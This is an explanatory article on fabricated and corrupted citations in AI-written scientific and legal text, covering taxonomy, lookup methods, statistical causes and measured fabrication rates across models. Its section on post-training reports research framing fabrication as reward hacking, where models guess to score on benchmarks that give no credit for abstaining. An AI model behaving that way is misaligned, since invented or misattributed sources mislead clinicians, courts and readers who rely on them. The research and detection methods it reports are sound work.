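# Fabricated citations in AI-written scientific and legal text, and defences that trace claims to their sources

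## What a citation asserts and the ways it can be false

A citation is a reference from one piece of writing to another, such as a journal article, book, statute or court decision. It credits earlier authors and lets readers check the source. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting which words are likely to follow, and people now use them to summarise medical research, draft papers and prepare court filings. The results often include citations, some of which refer to papers or cases that do not exist. Others attach invented quotations, findings or rulings to real ones. All of these faults are commonly called "hallucinations", but researchers, conference organisers and courts use the word for different faults, so this section begins with what a sound citation has to get right.

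### What the writer vouches for

Anyone who cites a source vouches that it exists, that the details given for it (authors, title, year, journal or court, page, identifier) are correct, and that it supports the claim it is cited for. A writer who quotes the source also vouches that it contains the quoted words. A lawyer who cites a decision also vouches that it is still good authority, meaning that no later court has overruled it and no legislature has displaced it. Medicine has a near parallel in retraction, when a journal withdraws a paper it has published.

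Any one of these can be false while the others are true. The table below applies them to two examples. The medical example is entirely invented. In it, "Early Surgery after Hip Fracture" (Okafor and Lindqvist, 2019) found fewer deaths among patients over 70 who had surgery within a day. The legal example starts from a real case, *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the US Supreme Court held that states may not segregate public schools by race. The summary, the brief and their errors are invented.

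| What fails | Medical summary | Legal brief | Name of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Cites Okafor and Lindqvist (2021), "Hip Fracture Surgery at Weekends". They wrote no such paper. | Cites *Halvorsen v. Topeka Transit Board* (1957). No court decided such a case. | Fabricated citation |
| Its details are right | Cites the 2019 paper, but dates it 2017 and adds a third author. | Cites *Brown* with the wrong volume number, 374 instead of 347. | Corrupted citation |
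| The quoted words are in it | Puts "no patient should wait overnight" in quotation marks. The paper has no such sentence. | Puts "a schoolhouse has no color" in quotation marks. The opinion has no such sentence. | False quotation |
| It supports the claim | Cites the paper to show that early surgery helps patients of 30. Everyone in the study was over 70. | Cites *Brown* for a duty to spend the same sum on every pupil. The Court decided no such thing. | Unsupported citation |
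| It still stands | Relies on the paper after the journal has retracted it. | Relies on *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) for separate schools. *Brown* rejected that rule for public education. | Retracted source; bad authority |

A fabricated citation refers to a work, case or statute that does not exist, while a corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets some details wrong. An unsupported citation may have every detail right, but the work does not support the claim it is cited for. A citation can be both corrupted and unsupported, for example if it gives the wrong year for a paper that does not support the claim.

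The research ethicists Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, draw similar distinctions, using citations of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn as examples. A reference to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that misspells his first name and gives the year as 1963 instead of 1962 is merely incorrect. Citing the same book for a claim about ethical standards in science misrepresents it, because Kuhn made no such claim there. A reference to a 1998 book by Kuhn on the ethics of science and technology is a hallucination, because he never wrote one. Resnik and Hosseini argue that only hallucinated citations can amount to research misconduct under US federal rules, and only when the citations serve as data, as in a review article, and the researcher neglected to check them.

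That is a ranking of blame, which differs from a ranking of harm. A doctor who acts on a false account of a real trial is no better off than one who acts on an invented trial, and the false account is harder to spot. This kind of error also predates language models. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis that found almost 17% of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate, about half of them seriously.

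Lexis, one of the two main commercial databases of American law, sorts bad citations in much the same way. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports the categories a Lexis representative described: a fictional citation, a fictional case name on a real but unrelated citation, and a fictional quotation or holding (the point of law that a court decided) attached to a real case. The fictional name on a real citation has no exact counterpart in Kuhn's bibliography. The case is fabricated, but its volume and page number lead to a different, real case.

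All these faults damage provenance, the recorded path from a statement back to the document, and ideally the passage, it came from. Legal citation records more of that path than scientific citation does. According to Wiki Law School's *Manual of Legal Citation/Cases*, a full reference includes the exact page relied on, where one is needed, and the later history of the case. A scientific reference usually identifies only the article, so a reader who doubts one sentence may have to search the whole paper for its basis.

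### How a reader looks up a source

Many journal articles carry a DOI (digital object identifier), a string of numbers and letters that stays the same if the publisher moves the article. The reader types the address of the DOI system's server into a browser, followed by the DOI. The DOI Foundation's *DOI® Resolution Documentation* explains that the server then finds the web address recorded for that DOI and redirects the browser there, normally to the publisher's page. If there is no record, the reader gets an error page headed "DOI Name Not Found".

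Biomedical papers often also have a PubMed ID (PMID), a number that identifies the paper's record in PubMed, the index that the US National Library of Medicine maintains. Readers can find the record by typing the number into PubMed's search box. According to the library's *PubMed User Guide*, these numbers never change and are never reused. Records can also link to errata and retraction notices, which help readers judge whether a paper is still reliable.

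Court decisions are published in reporters, which are series of numbered volumes. William & Mary Law School's guide to case citations uses the example *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954). The decision begins on page 483 of volume 347 of *United States Reports*, and the Court decided it in 1954. Most lawyers look up the citation in the legal databases Lexis or Westlaw rather than in the printed volume. To check whether the case is still good authority, they use a citator, an index of the later decisions that cite it, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw.

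A reference can be false even if its identifier opens the expected page. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, searched the literature on computing education for false references and found one with a real title, the right conference and a working DOI. The three authors it listed were all prominent in the field, but none of them had written the paper. A reader who checked only the link and the title would have missed the error. UNC Law Library reports that both legal databases have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case at the same citation. The reader therefore has to compare each field of the reference with the record, and even a perfect match shows only that the source exists and that its details are correct. Checking a quotation, or whether the source supports the claim, requires the text itself, which may be behind a paywall.

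### Why the definition changes every rate

Studies differ in how they classify a reference to a real paper when the only error is the year. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5…* (2026), a test of three chatbots on the skin condition rosacea, classes such a reference as inaccurate and reserves "hallucinated" for references that match no findable publication. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if the work does not exist or if at least two of title, first author and year are wrong, so a wrong year alone would not qualify. It would count towards the rate in *AI in conjunctivitis research* (2025), which is the share of all references that are "fake or inaccurate". *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2024) uses broader criteria, scoring a reference's relevance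 to the topic as well as its date and title.

The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions. Five graders each put all 70 to the chatbot, and the 350 answers contained 2,736 references. The graders marked 195 references (7.13%) as fabricated. Only 1,350 matched PubMed in all seven details checked, so about 51% had at least one error. Only 28 of the 350 answers had no faulty reference, so 92% of answers had at least one. The 7.13% may include real papers, because the graders also marked as hallucinated any study that PubMed does not index. Only one grader, a medical student, judged each answer.

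The number of hallucinated references found in published papers also depends on the definition used. Denny and colleagues began with 464 suspect references and confirmed 30 as hallucinated after repeated manual searches. Thirteen of the 30 were wholly invented, and the strictest definition would count only those. The other 17 joined a real title to false details, always including at least some false author names. They add that another group's taxonomy would label as hallucinated all 225 references in which they had found an error in the author field, most often a missing name.

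The rules for what counts as a fabricated citation differ most over author names. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts non-existent works and substantial mismatches in the author list, but not differences of year or venue. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, told the area chairs who oversaw its 2026 reviews that a reference is hallucinated if it adds names that do not belong to the paper, but not if it carries the whole author list of another publication. BibTeX, the software many scientists use to format references, often produces that second mistake. ICML also treats a wrong venue as forgivable only if the venue exists. A swapped author list could therefore be counted in *Phantom References* but lead to no more than a request for correction at ICML. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for software that verifies references, is stricter than either and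 classes a reference as a hallucination if no authoritative record matches all its essential fields, including the year. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) rescored citation checkers under different rules and found that the choice of rules even affects which checker scores best.

People misdated papers and dropped co-authors long before chatbots, so a wide rule blames AI for a good deal of ordinary carelessness. But a rule that counts only non-existent titles, like the one *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) adopts, would have missed more than half of the references that Denny and colleagues confirmed by hand. The separate terms remove the need to choose between these rules. The rates of fabricated and corrupted citations can both be correct for the same text, and neither measures how many citations are unsupported.

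### Summarising is a different task from listing references

Many of the medical tests ask a chatbot for references and check the ones it gives. When a user asks for a summary instead, the model may have the source text to work from. Suppose the hip-fracture paper in our invented example were real, and a user attached it and asked for a page on it. The model could copy the citation details from the first page. The remaining risks would mostly be in the quotation and the claim. The model might overstate a finding, leave out the age limit or put a paraphrase in quotation marks.

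A model that cites from memory, with no document supplied, can get every assertion in the table wrong. One answer can easily combine citations from memory with citations of a supplied document. The model may summarise an attached paper accurately and then add that "earlier trials agree", citing two references from memory. It may also take references from the paper's bibliography. Those works probably exist, but the model has only that paper's description of them to work from.

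The finished text seldom shows whether a sentence came from the model's memory or from retrieval, and researchers can lose track too. In the orthopaedic study, ChatGPT could turn on web search by itself, and Bernstein and colleagues did not record when it did, so their 7.13% figure covers an unknown mix of memory and retrieval. They also did not test whether the cited sources supported the claims, so they call their 49.34% of fully correct references an upper bound on the citations' reliability.

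### The path from model to reader

A citation in an AI-written text passes from the model to the author who uses the text, then to a reviewer or opposing counsel, and then to a reader who may act on it. Three of the main defences work while the model is still writing and take none of the author's time at the moment of use. Retrieval grounding fetches documents first and has the model write from them. Constrained decoding restricts the output, one token (a word or part of one) at a time, to a permitted set such as the identifiers of real documents. Calibrated abstention makes the system decline to answer or cite when a confidence score that matches its real accuracy falls below a set threshold.

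The author is the first person who can check whether a finished reference matches a real source. A citation checker, software that looks references up in bibliographic or legal databases, can help confirm that the source exists and that its details are correct. A support check tests whether the cited text backs the claim or contains the quotation. Some rules require authors to check their references. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules so that filers must verify that the authorities in their filings exist and are accurately cited.

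Reviewers and opposing counsel can run the same checks later, with less time and many more references. ICLR (2026), another machine-learning conference, used an automated system to flag suspect references in submissions. The system raised many false alarms, for example over translated titles of foreign-language papers, and at least three people reviewed every flagged submission before the organisers rejected any. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, rejected submissions with non-existent references during its 2026 review, then found over 100 more among its accepted papers in a final check before publication. Opposing counsel at least has a motive to look, since a fake case discredits the other side, as happened in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023.

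Finally, the reader can repeat any of these checks by hand, one reference at a time. A clinician between patients is unlikely to do that for a page with a dozen references.

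## How a language model comes to write a reference that does not exist

A language model that cites from memory writes a reference the way it writes any other text. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model does not look up the paper or case, so the same process produces both real and fabricated references.

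### One plausible piece at a time

Suppose the invented hip-fracture paper from earlier, "Early Surgery after Hip Fracture" (Okafor and Lindqvist, 2019), appeared a few times in a model's training data. A user asks for a reference on whether patients who break a hip at the weekend do worse. The table shows one possible answer step by step, with invented probabilities. Each row counts as a single draw, though a real model would need several tokens for most rows.

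| Next piece | Probability, given the text so far | Why it is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor | 0.30 | The name often appears near "hip fracture" |
| and Lindqvist | 0.80 | The two have published together |
| (2021). | 0.25 | Many papers on weekend care date from then; 2019 gets 0.20 |
| "Hip Fracture Surgery | 0.60 | Titles in the field often begin this way |
| at Weekends." | 0.50 | The user asked about weekends |
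| A leading orthopaedic journal | 0.40 | It prints many papers like this |

Each of these choices is plausible, and multiplying their probabilities gives this exact reference a probability of 0.0072, or about 1 in 140. Suppose the real 2019 paper gets 0.0024, because its title fits the question less well. The rest of the probability is spread over thousands of other combinations of names, years and titles, most of which match no paper either. Each fabrication is unlikely, but there are so many possible ones that the model will probably write one of them. The model is also unlikely to stop halfway through a reference. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is improbable, because training text seldom contains such retractions.

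In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One result was "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The journal is real, but the paper does not exist. Two of the surnames seem to come from one real study, and the opening of the title seems to come from another.

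Language models almost never get the format of a reference wrong, because every reference in the training text is an example of it, whereas the details of a particular work appear only where someone mentioned that work. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models write 108,000 computer-science references in eight citation styles. The style changed the error rate of any field, such as the title or author list, by less than four percentage points. Author lists were wrong most often, and no model got more than 14% of them right when asked for fifteen references at a time. Every model also got more titles wrong when asked for fifteen references than when asked for five, apparently because it listed the best-known works first.

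Very small models retain little more than the format of a reference. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found that eight of the nine political science references from a one-billion-parameter model were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Another small model used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Larger models also favour familiar names. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that invented references in scientific papers disproportionately credit prominent authors.

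### Why famous papers come out right

A model is much more likely to combine the parts of a reference correctly if the record appeared often in its training data. Outsiders can rarely count those appearances, so researchers use citation counts as a stand-in. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 did not exist. Among the real papers, the match between the generated and true details rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75). The fitted curve was steepest at about 90 citations, and from about 1,250 citations the model reproduced many records almost word for word.

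The model learns some parts of a record more readily than others. Accuracy on titles and first authors rose steadily with a paper's citation count, while accuracy on co-authors and journal names stayed near zero until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Accuracy on the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from the period when research on the topic was most active, which is how 2021 got into the hip-fracture reference. This uneven learning helps explain why corrupted citations outnumbered fabricated ones by four to one in his sample.

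Smith and colleagues measured the effect of a model's size as well. They collected 8,913 references from 38 models on 24 topics, and scored each from 0 to 1 on how well its details matched a real work and how relevant it was. For 16 models of known size they fitted this curve:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the model's size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the curve gives about 0.25 on a topic with 1,000 works and 0.57 on a topic with a million. Model size and the number of works together account for about 60% of the variation.

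Larger models also recall more obscure papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study, scored only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, compared with 0.90 on climate change. The study is correlational, and its lead author co-founded the service that graded the references, although his co-authors validated that service without using his ratings. If the pattern holds, a model that does well on famous papers can still fail when someone needs a reference on a narrow question.

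### The statistical argument

Kalai and Vempala look for the cause of fabricated references in what the model has to learn. They reject token-by-token generation as the explanation on statistical grounds, because any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities, so a model that produced whole references at once would face the same difficulty.

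Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training). Kalai and Vempala ask what errors a base model would make even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their argument covers arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the publication date of *The Shining*, which a model can learn only by encountering it, whereas it could work out a sum that was not in its training text.

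The argument rests on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training set holds a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The Good-Turing method estimates that about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people who are not in the training set. Facts that appeared once were nearly left out, so their number indicates how many others were left out. A model that imitates the source faithfully will state birthdays for people outside the training set about 20% of the time, and it will get nearly all of them wrong because birthdays follow no pattern from which it could infer them.

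Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. In the birthday case s is 0.2, E is 364 and N is a billion, so the two middle terms come to about 0.005 each and the bound is roughly 0.19 − δ.

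The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers it rates above a certain threshold and the total probability of those same answers in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because whenever the two totals differ, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its training score.

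Kalai and colleagues derive the bound from a more general link between generating statements and classifying them as true or false. Any model can be used as a classifier by counting as true every statement to which it gives more than a set probability. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice its error rate when classifying an even mix of true and false ones. If nothing in the training data separates true birthdays from false ones, the model will do badly at both tasks.

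Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on a simple model that chooses each item based only on the one before it. They trained it on film records (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year) and varied the share of records that appeared once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. They found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about them, could cut false output by up to 40%. This is consistent with the bound, since overconfidence increases δ.

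The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors, that the right answer to one question gives no clue to another, that each fact can be stated in only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice. Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate to be higher still when the text contains mistakes, facts have several wordings or users ask different questions.

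A model can avoid fabrication despite the bound by declining to answer. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never fabricates. The bound allows this because the system is badly calibrated in the sense of δ, as its answers no longer follow the pattern of the training text. Post-training can make a model less calibrated in this sense, so the bound applies fully only to base models.

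The argument is also weaker for references than for birthdays. Kalai and Vempala observe that most publications appear in training text more than once, since even an uncited paper may be listed on its authors' CVs and in several indexes. They conclude that statistics alone do not force models to invent references, and suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. The recall studies fit that explanation better, because GPT-4.1 often garbled papers with fifty citations, which had presumably appeared many times in its training text. Smith and colleagues propose that a model stores more facts than it has room to keep apart, so interference from other records obscures the rarer ones. They offer this as motivation for their curve and do not claim to have proved it.

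### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training ought to teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Suppose a model is sure of 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it declines to answer the other 40, and 64 on average if it guesses, but guessing also produces an average of 36 false answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers according to a stated confidence threshold.

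The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it does not show how much these tests contribute to fabricated citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for evidence by putting 900 questions on US federal case law, medicine and academic research to twelve versions of three open models, from the base model to the final release. Among post-trained versions, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation was 34% under a neutral prompt and 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. A prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources gave about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. Among base versions, the share fell from 9% under the neutral prompt to under 1% when the prompt asked for citations, but these versions seldom cited anything. A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked for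 citations, as the post-trained versions did.

These results fit the incentive account but don't confirm it. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure but real works, but the increase was not largest for those works. The main finding could also arise because a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two citations when asked for two. Most of the increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers and receives no score for its own, so imitating answers full of references may be enough to make a model fabricate them. A user who asks for sources as a precaution may therefore get more fabricated ones.

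### Signs that a reference is invented

The model's behaviour sometimes reveals that a reference is fabricated. In an early test, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had each of six models produce 1,000 titles on computer-science topics and searched the web for exact matches. They found none for 46.8% of GPT-4's titles. They then asked the same model three times, in separate sessions, who wrote each work, and measured how far the three answers agreed. The idea is that the model should name the same people each time if the work is real and well known, but vary its answer if the work is invented.

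For GPT-4, the authorship test reached an AUC of 0.88, meaning that a randomly chosen real title would score higher than a randomly chosen invented one about 88% of the time. Repeatedly asking whether the work existed did about as well. The authorship test fails when an invented title strongly suggests particular authors. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test also fails on real works whose authors the model never learned, and Chen and colleagues found that authors were the weakest field for every model they tested.

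More recently, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a 32-billion-parameter model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). They trained a separate probe for each field of a reference, and these distinguished correct entries from incorrect ones with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92. A probe trained on one field did little better than chance on any other. They also identified small sets of neurons that were more active when a field was wrong. Switching off the set for titles raised title accuracy from 76% to 83% in a small sample, and making those neurons four times as active cut it to 5%. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy, but across the five fields the advantage of the chosen neurons over random ones narrowly missed statistical significance.

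Naboulsi found a similar limit in an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on general true and false statements did not work on citations (AUC 0.43), but a probe trained on citations reached an AUC of 0.89 on questions outside its training set. Both studies suggest that fabrication leaves some trace inside the model, but that a general truth probe would miss it. Naboulsi adds that such a trace does not show that the model knows the citation is false. These probes also need access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

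### Errors with the right document in hand

A model given the document does not need to recall the record, but it still writes one token at a time, even inside quotation marks. The document makes the next word of the quotation very likely, but phrases common in the training text still have some probability. Suppose the model copies each token correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. A 25-token quotation then comes out intact with probability 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78, so more than one in five would contain a change. The most likely changes are towards more common wording, which makes them hard to notice.

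Language models can make mistakes about even very short texts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. The word was in the question, but the model received it as chunks of several letters rather than single characters. A related model that spelled the word out first got the right answer.

A model can misattribute a finding because papers describe other people's findings as well as their own. If Okafor and Lindqvist describe an earlier trial in their introduction, a summary may credit them with its result. A model can also confuse similar sources. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 had combined the author names from a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a type of image-generating model, with a title that sounded like a survey of the field. The real paper had more than 19,000 citations, so the error was not caused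 by the paper being obscure. GPT-4.1 was working from memory, but a model might confuse two similar papers in much the same way when given both.

Kalai and colleagues note that even when a model can search, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing if the search returns nothing conclusive. Search does make the evidence available, however. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, because a program that can check the output against the text can discard whatever does not match. This check is easy for a quotation and much harder for a paraphrase.

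## How often models invent references in medicine and science

One way to measure fabrication is to ask a model for references and look up each one. Researchers, many of them in medicine, have been doing this since soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The share of references they found to be fabricated ranges from none to nearly all, and much of that variation comes from how they asked and what they counted.

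### The first counts

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, collected six early studies that had checked a total of 732 references, 51% of which did not exist. The rates ranged from 17% of 178 references in one medical study to 94% of 18 in a geography study. One radiology study strongly affects the pooled figure because it supplied 343 of the references, 64% of which were fabricated.

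In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short literature reviews on subjects typical of first-year university essays, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. The prompt asked for about 2,000 words and at least five scholarly sources. They then searched for all 636 references, and browsed the relevant journal issue before concluding that an article did not exist. They counted a reference as real if some work matched or nearly matched its title and authors, even if the journal was wrong. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Many of the real references had wrong details, so only about a quarter of all GPT-3.5's references and three-fifths of GPT-4's were free of substantive error. Fabrication was more common among book chapters, including 70% of the 23 that GPT-4 cited.

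In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) used similar prompts two years later with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. They asked for six reviews of mental health topics with at least 20 references each. Of the 176 references, 35 (19.9%) did not exist, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors. The fabrication rate was close to GPT-4's in 2023, although the topics were more specialised.

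### Models working from memory

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) found that 85 of 300 references generated by three models (28.3%) did not exist. Including those 85, 165 references (55.0%) had some error. On 10 March 2026, they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, with web search switched off, to list ten papers from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries, strokes and similar emergencies. They told each model to use only its training data and not to fabricate. Two specialists, who did not know which model had written which reference, scored all 300 and agreed on 95% of them.

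DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. The fabrications clustered by topic. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull, but nine of ten on a complication of ruptured brain aneurysms. Each model answered each topic only once, and after allowing for the clustering, Seifi and Seyfi could not rule out chance as the explanation for the gap between GPT-5.3 and Grok-4. They also found that a missing DOI or PMID is a weak sign of fabrication, since 26.0% of the other references had no identifier either, compared with 54.1% of the fabricated ones.

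Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested far more models, partly by automating the checks. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked the models to supply it, again without web search. A program looked for each title in four indexes, and people reviewed every candidate match. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the model named a paper that the search did not find. Every field was correct in only 14.9%. Fifty of the passages had been published with a fabricated reference, so it may be harder to find real sources for them than for most passages.

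Fabrication rates also differed widely between models. The very small Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier about equally often (77.6% and 76.6%). In those references, Opus 4.6 got the authors right 78.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 28.7%. The usual error across all the models was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

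The five models first released in 2026 fabricated references 35.3% of the time, below the average for all 26 models. The newest came out in May 2026, and no comparable test of a later model seems to have appeared by early December. Later models may well do better, but newer versions do not always improve on older ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) used software to check 69,557 references from ten models in four fields. The fabrication rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

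### Chatbots that can search

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. ChatGPT-5 could do so in the orthopaedic test described earlier, where Bernstein and colleagues classed about 7% of its references as fabricated. At least half the answers contained no fabricated references, and the worst contained seven. The most common errors were wrong PMIDs (37.28% of references) and wrong titles (30.70%), while 7.24% had the wrong year. ChatGPT often shortened titles or blended those of two similar studies, and some PMIDs were wrong by a single digit. An earlier study of ChatGPT-4o mini found that 7.9% of its references on one of the same guidelines were fabricated. Bernstein and colleagues do not treat the difference as progress, because the prompts and search conditions differed.

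Two smaller tests, both with search enabled, had contrasting results. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, Kutluay and Kondil (2026) used a single session to ask ChatGPT-5.3 how to treat fractures that break the skin, then requested three PubMed-indexed references for each of the 15 steps it listed. Only 11 of the 45 references (24.4%) were fully accurate, and eight of those 11 were the same review article, cited for different steps. Another 15 (33.3%) could not be matched to a PubMed article. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5 four questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure, each worded four ways, and requested ten references each time. None of the references was fabricated.

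In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), thirteen health sciences librarians compared six chat tools with PubMed. They asked for articles on a method of patient education and on a diet for people with weakened immunity, then repeatedly asked for "additional" ones. OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, fabricated no references. Perplexity fabricated 10 of 334 (3%), Claude 27%, Copilot 42%, Gemini 63% and ChatGPT 125 of 177 (71%). The paper came out in October 2026, but the librarians collected the answers in August and September 2024, mostly from free versions, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

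Counting each distinct reference only once raised Copilot's rate of invented references from 42% to 73%. The tools kept returning the same real papers but rarely repeated an invented one, so counting repeats understates the share of distinct references that are invented.

In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's references. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40, but 34 of them mentioned guidelines without enough detail to look them up, and the reviewers could fully verify only three. A low fabrication rate is therefore not much use unless the references are specific enough to check.

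| Study | Models | References checked | Number requested | Web search | Counted as fabricated | Fabricated | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 222, 414 | At least 5 | Not stated | No near match on title and authors | 55%, 18% | About 26%, 62% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | 176 | At least 20 | Not stated | No close match on title and authors | 19.9% | 44% |
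| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 | 300 | 10 | Off | Not found in any database searched | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models | 24,518 responses | 1 | Off | Title not found in four indexes | 55.4% | 14.9% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | 2,736 | No set number | Available, use not recorded | Non-existent or not in PubMed | 7.13% | 49.34% |
| Kutluay and Kondil | ChatGPT-5.3 | 45 | 3 per step | On | No matching PubMed article; includes books and guidelines | 33.3% | 24.4% |
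| Di Febo and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | 154 | 10 | On | Untraceable by DOI or title | 0% | Not reported |
| Ettien and colleagues | Six chat tools | 1,004, plus OpenEvidence's | No set number | Varied by tool | No matching source | 0% to 71% | Not reported |

### Why the rates differ

Tests of the same model can produce very different fabrication rates. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models list references in 40 areas of computer science and used software to check more than 330,000 of them. GPT-5 fabricated 50.92% of its references, about seven times the rate that Bernstein and colleagues found for ChatGPT-5 in orthopaedics. A manual check of 400 references that the software had rejected showed that it was right about 392, so false alarms cannot explain much of the difference.

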